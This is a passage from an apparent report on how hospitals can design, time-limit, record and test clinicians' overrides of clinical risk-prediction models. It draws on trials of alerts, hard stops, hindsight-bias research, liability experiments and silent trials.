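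Yet the alert seems to have worked. Patients whose doctors saw it received the recommended care more often than patients under usual care (49.9% against 34.6%), so many doctors evidently acted on the advice outside the alert window. A hospital should therefore search the chart for a matching order before it counts an override as a rejection. A signed order can be misleading too. In four cases the patient told the doctor that a drug on the list was a mistake, and the doctor had apparently ordered it through the alert by accident.

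### A short list of reasons

The doctors also typed 98 comments, and these show what the list lacked. Most fit one of three answers:

| Answer | Comments that belong here | What happens to the patient | How the developer counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction is wrong | "Does not have CKD", "Repeat BP normal" | The alert closes | As a disagreement, after checking the inputs |
| Right, but not now | "going to the ED" | The alert returns at a time the clinician chooses | As a problem of timing |
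| Right, but not for this patient | "Pt refuses", "angioedema to ACE!" | The alert stops recommending this step | As a problem with the recommended action |

(CKD is chronic kidney disease, and angioedema is a dangerous swelling that ACE inhibitors, one of the recommended types of drug, can cause.)

Mayo's snooze button combined all three answers. With this list, a specialist could choose the third for a patient whose symptoms were already under control, and the hospital would not count that patient against the model. Comments such as "Not PCP", from doctors who were not the patient's primary care physician, don't fit any of the three. These cases need a button that forwards the prediction to the right person, because someone still has to answer it.

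An answer of "right, but not now" is provisional. A doctor who repeats a blood pressure measurement is testing whether the alert was right, and if the new reading is normal, the case belongs under "wrong". The record system can look for the second reading and prompt the doctor to confirm or change the answer. It can also track how many doctors who choose "will repeat the measurement" ever record another one. If only a third do, the hospital should stop treating that choice as a reason.

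Three answers with an optional comment are probably enough at the bedside. A longer list would in theory distinguish more cases, but it would give busy people more to read and more incentive to pick the first option. A staff member can later sort a sample of the "wrong" answers into faulty data, outdated data and poor estimates.

### Written justifications

Some designers want to make overriding harder, on the theory that a clinician with a good reason won't mind writing it down. The best evidence comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing, whose design Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013) describe in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a cold, acute bronchitis or another infection that antibiotics don't help, a window showed a summary of the guideline and a prompt to type a reason in her own words. The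 reason went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If she left the box empty, the record read, "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." If she cancelled the antibiotic, no such note appeared in the record.

The trial ran for 18 months with 248 clinicians at 47 practices. In practices with the justification prompt, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices, where clinicians received only education about the guidelines. After adjustment, the prompt accounted for an extra fall of 7 percentage points.

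The effect faded after the prompt was removed. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that over the next year the rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group. The difference was no longer statistically significant. Clinicians had apparently responded to having to explain themselves, and most had not permanently changed their minds about antibiotics.

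Persell and colleagues chose the design partly because it makes following the guideline the default, so clinicians have to explain only their departures from it. That makes sense for a treatment that guidelines advise against for these diagnoses, but a prediction doesn't have a guideline's authority. If a hospital requires a written explanation from everyone who rejects a score, it will discourage correct overrides as well as wrong ones. The reasons that Parikh and colleagues required may have kept their opt-out rate down in this way.

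Requiring a written justification is easier to defend when a wrong override does far more harm than a wrong confirmation, such as when a doctor dismisses an alert for a treatable emergency. Even then, the hospital should keep notes for colleagues ("Looks well, eating, no fever") in the patient's chart and feedback for the developer ("The model seems to overrate lactate") outside it. Few doctors would write such feedback where patients and lawyers might read it.

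### Second signatures

A hospital can also require a second person to approve an override. *Strategies for Appropriate Test Utilization* (Procop, 2014) describes a similar rule for expensive genetic tests at Cleveland Clinic. Doctors who regularly treated the relevant diseases could order the tests for outpatients themselves, but other doctors needed approval from a geneticist, an authorised colleague or the laboratory. The rule prevented 273 tests and saved about $711,000 in about two years. Procop does not report how many of the 273 patients would have benefited from the test.

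Whether a second reading is worthwhile depends on how often overrides are wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, clinicians who reviewed all of them entered 78 overrides, 60 right and 18 wrong, and left 40 errors among the 922 predictions they accepted. Suppose a second reader takes 2 minutes per case and, like the first, catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct answers. Reading the 78 overrides would take 2.6 hours and remove about 10 errors on balance, worth nearly 10 hours at 60 minutes each. Reading the 922 acceptances would take almost 31 hours and remove about 6. (The errors in that group are too rare, at 4.3%, to pass the 8.6% limit for a worthwhile review.)

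The calculation depends on the second reader thinking independently, but a junior doctor asked to countersign a consultant's decision may not. Sanchez and colleagues proposed asking the second reader a neutral question that does not reveal the first answer. Holding the override until the second reader signs also makes the patient wait, so it is usually safer to let the override take effect and have the second reader check it soon afterwards. The first clinician then has no extra work, so the check doesn't discourage her from objecting.

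### Limits on the size of an adjustment

If clinicians can change the risk value, a designer may want to limit the change, for instance to 10 percentage points either way. The research on such limits comes from forecasting outside medicine. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) gave people a choice between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, with money at stake for accuracy. Participants chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly, and they forecast better as a result. A small allowance may therefore be enough to make people willing to use a model.

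Paul Goodwin, Robert Fildes and colleagues tested the opposite restriction in an experiment on product sales forecasts, *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (2011). Their software blocked small adjustments, which tend to waste effort. People made fewer needless changes, but they also skipped some useful ones and made others too large, and their forecasts were less accurate.

Neither experiment involved a patient, and a clinician's largest adjustments may be the ones that matter most. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk and their doctors want to raise it to 60%. For some of these patients the doctors are right, perhaps because of a bleed that isn't in the record yet, and for the rest the model is right. The table shows the average squared error in percentage points, a measure that penalises large misses heavily:

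| How often the doctors are right | No changes allowed | Changes of up to 10 points | Any change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 320 | 260 | 1,280 |
| 50% | 800 | 500 | 800 |
| 80% | 1,280 | 740 | 320 |

The limit gives the best average in the first two rows and is much worse than free adjustment in the third. But the average doesn't account for the threshold at which the hospital acts. With a limit of 10 points, no score can rise above 30%, so if the hospital acts at 50%, every patient whose doctor correctly recognised the danger stays below that threshold. A hospital could instead accept any value, act on it, and send unusually large changes to a second reader.

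### Hard stops

A hard stop is the strongest form of friction. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, define it as an alert that prevents the user from going ahead, or lets them do so only after a substantial step such as calling an expert. Two American hard stops, both from older kinds of alert, had very different results.

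Cleveland Clinic used a hard stop to prevent duplicate laboratory tests. A doctor who ordered a test for the second time in a day could get it only by phoning the laboratory's client services, where staff recorded the doctor's name, department and reason. According to a summary by IVTeam, the stop blocked 11,790 duplicate orders over two years, and the hospital received no reports of harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) notes that doctors overrode only 3% of the alerts by phone.

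Physician's Weekly reports that doctors made 414 requests for an override and the laboratory granted every one. The required phone call therefore worked because most doctors gave up or didn't think the repeat test was worth a call, not because the laboratory screened out bad reasons. Many had not read the alert, which told them to call, and tried several times to get past it on the computer.

*Reducing duplicate testing* (Procop, Keating and colleagues, 2015) compared this stop with an alert that doctors could dismiss without giving a reason. The stop prevented 92.3% of duplicates and the ordinary alert 42.6%. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain, because the clinic used the stop at its main hospital and the ordinary alert at its regional hospitals, which had a different mix of staff. The clinic began with a dozen tests that no patient should need twice in a day, consulted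 the whole medical staff, and left out any test that people argued about.

The second example, which ended worse, comes from *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011), which describes a randomised trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned orders that would combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding more likely in patients who take warfarin. For half of the clinicians, the computer blocked these orders unless they called the pharmacist or entered that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. The other half got the usual warning call from a pharmacist.

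Clinicians dropped the order, meaning they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, after 57% of the 194 hard stops. In the control group, they did so on 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the alert would have fired. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined.

The ethics board had at first doubted whether it was right to withhold the alert from the control group. It ended the trial early because the alert delayed or prevented necessary treatment for four patients in the group that had it. One received the antibiotic three days late, two received warfarin one and three days late, and a critically ill patient didn't receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But only 52 patients in that group had triggered an alert, so the four made up about one in 13 of them. The trial did not establish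 how many bleeds the alert had prevented, and Strom and Schinnar leave open whether it did more good than harm.

The two stops differed mainly in what happened when a doctor gave up on the order. At Cleveland Clinic, the patient already had a result from the same day. In Philadelphia, the patient might go without a drug he needed, and nothing on the screen gave anyone a reason to look again. Strom later told HCPLive that such alerts should be used "extremely judiciously", where no alternative exists. He gave the example of a pregnant woman prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects.

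A hospital can't keep adding friction to overrides, because friction raises k, the personal burden of objecting in the earlier condition for a worthwhile override. Suppose a right override saves 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 10. If objecting requires a phone call that takes 5 minutes of the clinician's time, she needs to be more than 75% sure before she objects. Friction is meant to deter doubtful overrides, and it deters those first, but once the call takes 10 minutes, she won't object even when she is certain, so good overrides are lost too.

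Few predictions justify a hard stop against overriding. Cleveland Clinic could name tests that nobody needs twice in a day, but no hospital can say that a doctor should never reject a predicted 40% risk of death. With some sepsis models, most alerts are false. Less forceful designs can also change behaviour. Horng and colleagues put a red border around the checkbox of any test already ordered during the same emergency visit. Duplicate laboratory orders fell by 49% and duplicate scans by 40%, but duplicate drug orders did not fall, and the study was a before-and-after comparison in one department. A review screen could mark unusual entries the same way. If a doctor types 4% where the model gives 40%, a coloured border would prompt her to check for a slip and still let her continue.

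### What the rules require

As of October 2026, the main European and American rules give clinicians some power to disagree with software but leave the design of the correction control to developers and hospitals.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. The article requires a second person's confirmation only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. The act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The Union has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

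The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on decision-support software, revised in January 2026, explains when such software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition, set by statute, is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption. The condition covers what the software shows clinicians, but doesn't require a correction control or a record of their responses.

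The federal rule for certifying electronic record systems comes closest to specifying a record. Under the version issued in 2024, a certified system must let users give feedback on decision support and let the hospital export it with the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This requirement covers support based on published evidence, such as guideline reminders, but not predictive models. A hospital that stored only the listed items would know that a doctor had objected on a certain day, but not the model's score, the model version or the data on the screen. The government proposed in December 2025 to remove many certification requirements, so a hospital should check the current text.

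## Deciding when corrections are allowed

What an override means depends on when the doctor entered it. A change to "high risk" an hour after the prediction is a forecast, but the same change, with the same reason, describes what has already happened if the doctor enters it after the patient has collapsed. A hospital that mixes the two can't tell how well its clinicians predict outcomes, so it needs a correction window, the period in which it accepts a correction as a judgement made at the time.

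### How a known outcome misleads

Knowing an outcome makes people overestimate how foreseeable it was (hindsight bias) and judge the quality of a decision by how things turned out (outcome bias).

In the earlier invented example, a doctor saw a 71-year-old man with pneumonia sitting up and eating, and lowered the model's estimated risk of death from 40% to 15%. If the man dies two weeks later, a colleague who then says "I would have put him at 50%" is probably showing hindsight bias. A colleague who accepts that 15% was a fair estimate but calls the override careless because the man died is showing outcome bias. His death proves very little either way, since about 15 in 100 patients with a true risk of 15% die.

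Hindsight bias is mainly a danger when clinicians enter corrections late, and outcome bias when somebody grades the corrections afterwards.

### The founding experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight in 1975, and a medical safety journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). One of the accounts he used concerned a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, according to the online essay *Hindsight bias*. Students estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four groups each heard that a different outcome had happened, so at least three heard something false. A fifth group gave its estimates without hearing any result.

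People who had heard an outcome gave it a higher probability, whether or not it was likely and whether or not the report was true. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account mattered. Most of them didn't notice the effect. In two further experiments, Fischhoff found that people overestimated what they would have known without the answer, and what others had known without it. This lack of awareness is a problem for review screens, because a hospital can ask a clinician to enter what she would have said yesterday, but she can't reliably leave out what she has learned since.

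Hal Arkes and colleagues used the same five-group design in 1981 with 75 physicians and an ambiguous case that had four possible diagnoses. Physicians who were told that one of the less likely diagnoses was correct said they would have given it a much higher probability than uninformed physicians actually did. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias by, among other things, asking people to judge a surgeon's decision to operate. People rated the decision lower when the patient died, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both versions.

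Fischhoff's own result is well known, but attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists three attempts. One succeeded, with 890 participants, and two failed, one of them in 2025. More recent experiments with clinicians are therefore better evidence here than the original study.

### Recent experiments with clinicians

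Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) measured outcome bias and hindsight bias in the same physicians (*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight*). They sent 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners four written cases in which the care ranged from excellent to poor. The researchers randomly told each physician that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. The physicians then rated the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

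| Case and quality of care | Rated adequate: good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome | Estimated chance of a bad outcome: good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 88% | 84% | 44% | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Trauma, below average | 43% | 31% | 9% | 32% | 32% | 44% |
| Chest pain, poor | 24% | 8% | 5% | 38% | 49% | 62% |

In the fourth case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, knowing the outcome made no significant difference to how physicians rated the care or estimated the chance of a bad outcome. The effects were large in the other cases. Physicians who knew that the patient with abdominal pain had done badly were about half as likely to call the care adequate as those who didn't know the outcome, and their estimates of the chance of a bad outcome were more than twice as high.

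The middle columns of each group show that good outcomes mislead reviewers too. In the chest pain case, a bad outcome hardly lowered the ratings because they were already very low, but a good outcome tripled the share of physicians who rated the poor care adequate. A hospital that reviews only the cases that ended badly will miss the bad overrides that happened to do no harm. The physicians' years of experience made no difference. But they were judging other people's care from written cases, and may judge their own care more or less harshly.

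In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam asked 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners to mark six invented cases. In each, a trainee settled on one diagnosis without considering or testing for another plausible one. In one case, the trainee treated breathlessness as pneumonia and never considered a clot in the lung. Each case had two versions that differed only in the ending, and every supervisor saw three good endings and three bad ones.

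Supervisors gave the same diagnostic reasoning by a trainee an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The lowest pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average fell from a pass to a fail when the outcome was bad. The supervisors marked each case again after writing feedback, and the scores did not change significantly. About 97% of their feedback was about the trainee's reasoning rather than the result, so someone reading it would have had no hint that the criticism depended on what happened to the patient.

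Every version of the experiment included an outcome, so it can't show which score was fairer. The trainee did overlook something in both versions. Van Sassen and colleagues also describe earlier studies with similar results. In a study by Zwaan and colleagues, physicians found twice as many errors in an ambiguous case when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. In one by Caplan, reviewers more often judged care inadequate when the same kind of case ended in permanent rather than temporary injury.

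Hindsight may change which evidence clinicians focus on. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave groups of doctors a letter about a psychiatric patient and revealed the outcome halfway through the discussion. Doctors who learned that the patient had killed someone paid more attention than before to passages about danger to others. They kept their preferred treatment plans but built a story that explained the killing. The results are preliminary and come from ten participants. If the pattern holds, the reason field on a late correction is as vulnerable to hindsight as the risk value, because the clinician will sincerely cite evidence that had not seemed important to her at the time.

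### What late corrections do to the data

Suppose a model labels 100 patients "low risk" and is wrong about 10 of them, who later deteriorate. Before anyone knows the outcomes, clinicians change 8 labels to "high risk". Four of these changes are correct, so the clinicians have caught 40% of the errors. The record stays open to corrections, and clinicians change the other 6 wrong labels after those patients deteriorate.

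| | Corrections before the outcome | All corrections in the open record |
|---|---|---|
| Labels changed | 8 | 14 |
| Changed rightly | 4 | 10 |
| Changed wrongly | 4 | 4 |
| Errors caught | 40% | 100% |
| Share of corrections that were right | 50% | 71% |
| Labels wrong at the end | 10 | 4 |

The clinicians have the same foresight in both columns. The last row is the most misleading. Counting only corrections made in time, review did not change the number of wrong labels, because clinicians corrected 4 wrong labels and made 4 correct ones wrong. In the open record, errors fall from 10 to 4, which a manager could reasonably take as proof that review works. If clinicians also later reversed their 4 mistaken changes, their judgement would look perfect in that record.

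The damage also affects anything built on the record. A comparison between clinicians and the model would favour the clinicians because they had already seen the answers. A developer might wrongly conclude that doctors can spot these patients at the bedside, and look for a sign that doesn't exist.

Researchers call the general problem data leakage, which *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes as training or testing on information that nobody had when the prediction was due. It is common even among specialists. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 92 studies that used a public hospital database to make predictions about a patient's current stay. In 37 of them, the researchers used diagnosis codes that the hospital finalised only after the patient went home.

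### When to close the window

A hospital can stop accepting corrections at a fixed time, when the outcome occurs, or as soon as a test result largely settles whether the prediction was right.

| The window closes | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At a fixed time after the prediction arrives | Simple, and the same for every patient | The outcome may come first |
| At the outcome | No entry can follow the event itself | Some patients never have an outcome, and staff may record it late |
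| At the first revealing test | Shuts out answers read off a result | Somebody has to list the tests in advance |

A less obvious fault of closing the correction window only at the outcome is that clinicians will look skilful at recognising low-risk patients because they had longer to watch them. Suppose patients have a 20% risk of sepsis in the next 12 hours, spread evenly over that time. Of 100 such patients, 15 have developed sepsis after nine hours, and 5 of the remaining 85 still will, so the risk among those who remain is about 6%. A doctor who then lowers the score to 6% is right, but she has only noticed that nothing has happened yet. Clinicians will make many such corrections for patients who stay well, but they have only an hour to correct the score of a patient who deteriorates after one hour.

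It is therefore sensible to close the window at whichever of the three comes first, with a fixed limit that is short compared with the prediction horizon. Clinicians had 24 hours to cancel default palliative care orders, which would be a small part of a 30-day mortality horizon but twice as long as a 12-hour horizon. The limit also has to suit the pace of the ward. At Johns Hopkins, a three-hour window would have excluded nearly a fifth of the clinicians' answers to sepsis alerts.

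Closing the correction window does little good unless the hospital also protects what is in the record. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends freezing the information that was visible when the prediction was made. A blood test result counts as visible from when it appeared in the record, not from when a nurse drew the blood, which may have been an hour earlier. When Chen and colleagues couldn't establish when a result in a hospital's notes had become available, they assumed the latest plausible day, so that a mistake would hide information instead of revealing it too soon. A hospital can follow the same principle when it is unsure when a result became available.

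Entries should be append-only, so staff can add new ones but can't edit or delete old ones. Anything that arrives after the window closes goes into a separate field for late comments, with its time and the reason it is late. The hospital shouldn't count these comments as forecasts, but they can be very useful, for instance when a doctor explains what she now thinks the model missed.

### Keeping later knowledge from reviewers

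Hospitals will also want to judge some corrections afterwards, and reviewers should use only what the clinician could have known at the time. Two research protocols from 2026 show ways to do this.

In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), annotators answered questions about patients with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. They had to ignore documents dated after each question's cut-off date and, where earlier documents conflicted, prefer the most recent. They could tick a box to abstain when the record did not clearly support an answer. Two annotators reviewed each patient independently, without seeing any model output, and the system stored every response with a timestamp. For one group of patients, however, the annotators used their hospital's ordinary record system, so the cut-off apparently depended on them following the instruction.

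Chen and colleagues used software to control when annotators could see evidence and change their ratings. The annotators judged decisions that AI systems had made at successive points in a patient's stay. The page unlocked these points in order, showing only the evidence available by then, and annotators could not revise a rating after submitting it. In a second task, they rated how a system continued after different kinds of feedback, and saw the proposed correction only after the software had locked their ratings.

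But the annotators knew the patient's final diagnosis. Chen and colleagues supplied it because it helps people recognise risks that the AI overlooked, and they acknowledge that it invites hindsight bias. They also had an AI model rate the decisions, and gave it rules against this bias, such as not penalising a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it. The Rotterdam supervisors' comments were already almost entirely about process, which suggests that a rule may not be enough.

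The same research also gives a reason to hide later information from reviewers instead of asking them to ignore it. Chen and colleagues gave language models a patient's complete record and asked what they would do at a stated earlier time. In 51% of these decisions, the models explicitly relied on results that did not exist yet. This figure can't be applied to human reviewers, but Fischhoff's participants were no better at setting aside what they had learned.

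The strictest of these designs hides the outcome completely. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), intensive care clinicians saw only what the record contained eight hours after the patient arrived. They predicted whether the patient would die, then saw the AI's prediction, still without knowing the outcome. A hospital could have a second group of doctors judge a sample of old predictions this way.

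*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) took nearly the opposite approach. Physicians who edited marking criteria for an AI's answers could see what later happened to the patient. The criteria locked when the AI's answer appeared, but a button let the physicians go back and change them. Such a button may suit a project meant to produce the best possible criteria, but it would defeat the purpose of the lock in a correction record.

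Even perfectly blinded reviewers can disagree about whether a decision was an error. When ten of Chen's annotators rated the same 50 decisions, their agreement on whether a decision contained an error was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) recommends rating the evidence for an error on a scale, for example from "virtually none" to "virtually certain", instead of answering yes or no. Reviewers can then record that they were unsure whether an override was an error.

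### A 12-hour sepsis prediction

Suppose a ward displays each patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next 12 hours. The window closes two hours after a clinician on duty opens the prediction, when a lactate or blood culture result arrives, or when somebody diagnoses sepsis, whichever comes first. One invented patient's record might look like this:

| Time | What happens | What the system does |
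|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The model predicts a 6% risk of sepsis by 20:00 | Saves the score, the model version and the data shown |
| 08:20 | The doctor opens the prediction | Sets the time limit at 10:20 |
| 09:10 | She finds the patient confused and breathing fast, enters 35% and orders a lactate test | Counts 35% as a judgement made at the time, and sends the order at once |
| 10:00 | The lactate result is high | Closes the window |
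| 10:05 | A colleague enters 80% and orders antibiotics | Sends the order at once, shows 80% on the ward list, and stores it as a late entry |
| 11:15 | The team diagnoses sepsis | Records the outcome |
| 15:00 | The laboratory finds that a blood count used at 08:00 came from another patient | Adds a data correction and recalculates the 08:00 score as 14% |
| A week later | A reviewer judges the 09:10 entry | Shows her the data available at 09:10 and hides the rest |

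The evaluation counts the doctor's 35% and the model's 6%, but not the colleague's 80%. His estimate was better, but he arrived 55 minutes later and had a test result that the doctor did not have when she answered, so the hospital should not credit him with better foresight.

The 08:00 prediction now has two scores, and both are needed. The doctor saw the 6%, so it belongs in any study of how clinicians respond to the screen. The 14% is a fairer test of the model, because the 6% was calculated from the wrong blood count.

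### Errors found late and changes in care

If the window had excluded every later entry in the timeline, the hospital would have lost the laboratory's discovery, and the false blood count might have gone on distorting the patient's scores. Corrections to the data should therefore have no deadline. They rest on something anyone can check, such as the label on a tube, so hindsight is much less likely to bias them.

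A patient's outcome influences which errors people find. Plaum and colleagues point out that people probably investigate cases with poor outcomes more often than cases that went well. If a laboratory traces mislabelled samples only after a patient is harmed, mislabelling will appear from the record to lead to harm nearly every time. The hospital should include what prompted the search in the data correction, and should also check patients who did well for the same fault.

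A more serious objection is that a lock might delay treatment, which no gain in data quality would justify. If a doctor tries to raise a patient's predicted risk after the period for corrections has ended, she may waste time looking for another way to do it, or give up.

The interface should keep the care decision separate from the evaluation record. The clinician can change the risk value, the orders and the plan at any time, and ward staff always see the latest version. For the evaluation record, the system marks in the background which entries arrived within the correction window. The clinician doesn't need to know whether the window is open, so no field needs to appear locked. When the model runs again with new data, it produces a new prediction with its own window.

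Clinicians may also object that a frozen first answer makes a sensible change of mind look like an error. Zwaan and Singh give the example of a patient with a cough and a slight fever who is diagnosed with influenza on day 1. Two days later the fever is higher, and an X-ray shows pneumonia. The first doctor may have missed something, or the pneumonia may not have existed yet. An append-only record can't show which happened, but it keeps both answers and the evidence behind each. Overwriting the record with "pneumonia" would make the first visit look like a plain mistake.

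### Fear of blame

A permanent record of every disagreement may change what clinicians do. If a doctor wrongly overrides a prediction, the record shows that she rejected a correct warning, and people who know the outcome will read it. In several experiments, members of the public have acted as jurors in such cases.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults were each given one of four stories about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice and a patient who came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the American experiments as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold a physician liable if the physician rejected AI advice. It adds that court-appointed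 experts decide such cases in some legal systems, so a finding about jurors doesn't automatically apply there.

In a later experiment, more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality, such as bleeding in the brain. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants blamed the radiologist more when an AI system had found the abnormality, and the researchers warn that this could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. AZmed, which sells such systems, reports in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist when the AI had disagreed. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that participants were more lenient when the AI had also missed the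 abnormality.

The patient is harmed in all of these stories, so they can't show how jurors would see an override that saved someone. Such a case would rarely reach court, so clinicians can expect blame for wrong overrides and little credit for right ones.

The earlier condition for a worthwhile override can include this. Again let q be the chance that the override is right:

q × (benefit + blame for wrongly agreeing) > (1 − q) × (harm + blame for wrongly overriding)

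Suppose a right override saves 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 10. If the reviewer expects equal blame for wrongly agreeing with the model and wrongly overriding it, she should override whenever q, the chance that overriding is right, is above 50%, however heavy the blame. But if the blame for wrongly agreeing feels as bad to her as losing 10 minutes, and the blame for wrongly overriding feels as bad as losing 30, she will override only when q is above 67%. Blame pushes her towards agreement only when it is heavier for wrong overrides, and the juror experiments suggest that it is.

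The experiments measured what jurors thought, and none tested whether doctors who fear a lawsuit override the model less often. Doctors may not know how jurors react, or may fear being blamed for following the model. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible enough cause of automation bias for a hospital to take precautions, but it is not an established one.

The same line of research supports some precautions. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors judged the radiologist less severely when they learned the AI's error rates. A hospital that shows the model's false alarm rate next to each prediction, and saves it with the other frozen data, could produce that figure if anyone later asked why a doctor dismissed an alert. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 participants.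 Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist reviewed it twice, although the error was the same. A screen that records the clinician's judgement before showing the prediction would document two such reviews.

Fear of blame is also a reason to make the record append-only. A doctor who accepted a "low risk" score for a patient who then collapsed has a motive to go back and enter an override. She gains nothing by doing so if the system timestamps the override and keeps her first answer.

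## Testing the review and learning from corrections

A timestamped record shows what clinicians did with each prediction, but the hospital still has to test whether their review catches errors. A sensible order is a silent trial, a simulation with planted errors, a limited launch, and then monitoring for as long as the model is in use. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of models for choosing heart rhythm drugs, recommends a similar sequence, with a randomised trial before routine use.

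| Stage | Who sees the predictions | What the hospital learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | No clinician treating the patients | How often the model is wrong about current patients | How clinicians respond |
| Simulation | Clinicians reviewing past cases | What share of planted errors they catch | How carefully they review on a busy ward |
| Limited launch | Clinicians on a few wards | How long reviews take and how many predictions go unanswered | How the review handles rare errors |
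| Monitoring | All users | Whether error rates are changing | What would have happened without the model |

### Silent trials and planted errors

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients but clinicians don't see the results. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis (kidney swelling caused by blocked urine flow) in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, which is no better than random ranking. Without the trial, clinicians would have reviewed these predictions. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format differed from the earlier data. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two silent datasets.

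Silent trials can be large. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London stored length-of-stay predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that a team in Britain's National Health Service used a silent period to choose a chest X-ray system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

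There is no agreed method for running silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles, included 75, and found no formal guidelines and little agreement even on terminology. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap in knowledge. They are developing guidance through their project, CANAIRI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

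To test whether clinicians would notice the model's errors, which a silent trial can't show, the hospital can give them past cases on the real review screen and deliberately make some of the predictions wrong. These errors should resemble faults that the silent trial revealed, such as a missing laboratory result, and should include missed patients as well as false alarms. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* advises developers to test their systems on difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal, but this doesn't test whether reviewers notice the model's errors.

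Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 60 planted errors, or 80%. The 95% interval around that figure is

80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60)

or about 10 percentage points either way. Halving the margin would take four times as many errors. The calculation also assumes 60 separate errors. If ten reviewers each see the same six errors, there are 60 readings, but the result depends heavily on how hard those six happen to be.

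The test also needs correct predictions, because reviewers may wrongly change some of them. If one case in ten contains an error, 60 errors require 600 cases. At two minutes each, that is 20 hours of work, or two hours for each of ten clinicians. The 540 correct cases would be enough to estimate a 2% rate of wrong corrections to within about one percentage point. A higher share of errors would save time but might make reviewers unusually suspicious. Clinicians who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so the 80% is best treated as optimistic.

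Errors planted to test reviewers don't belong in live care. A false "low risk" score could delay treatment, and a false alarm could lead to unnecessary treatment. Clinicians who learned of the practice would also have good reason to doubt real warnings.

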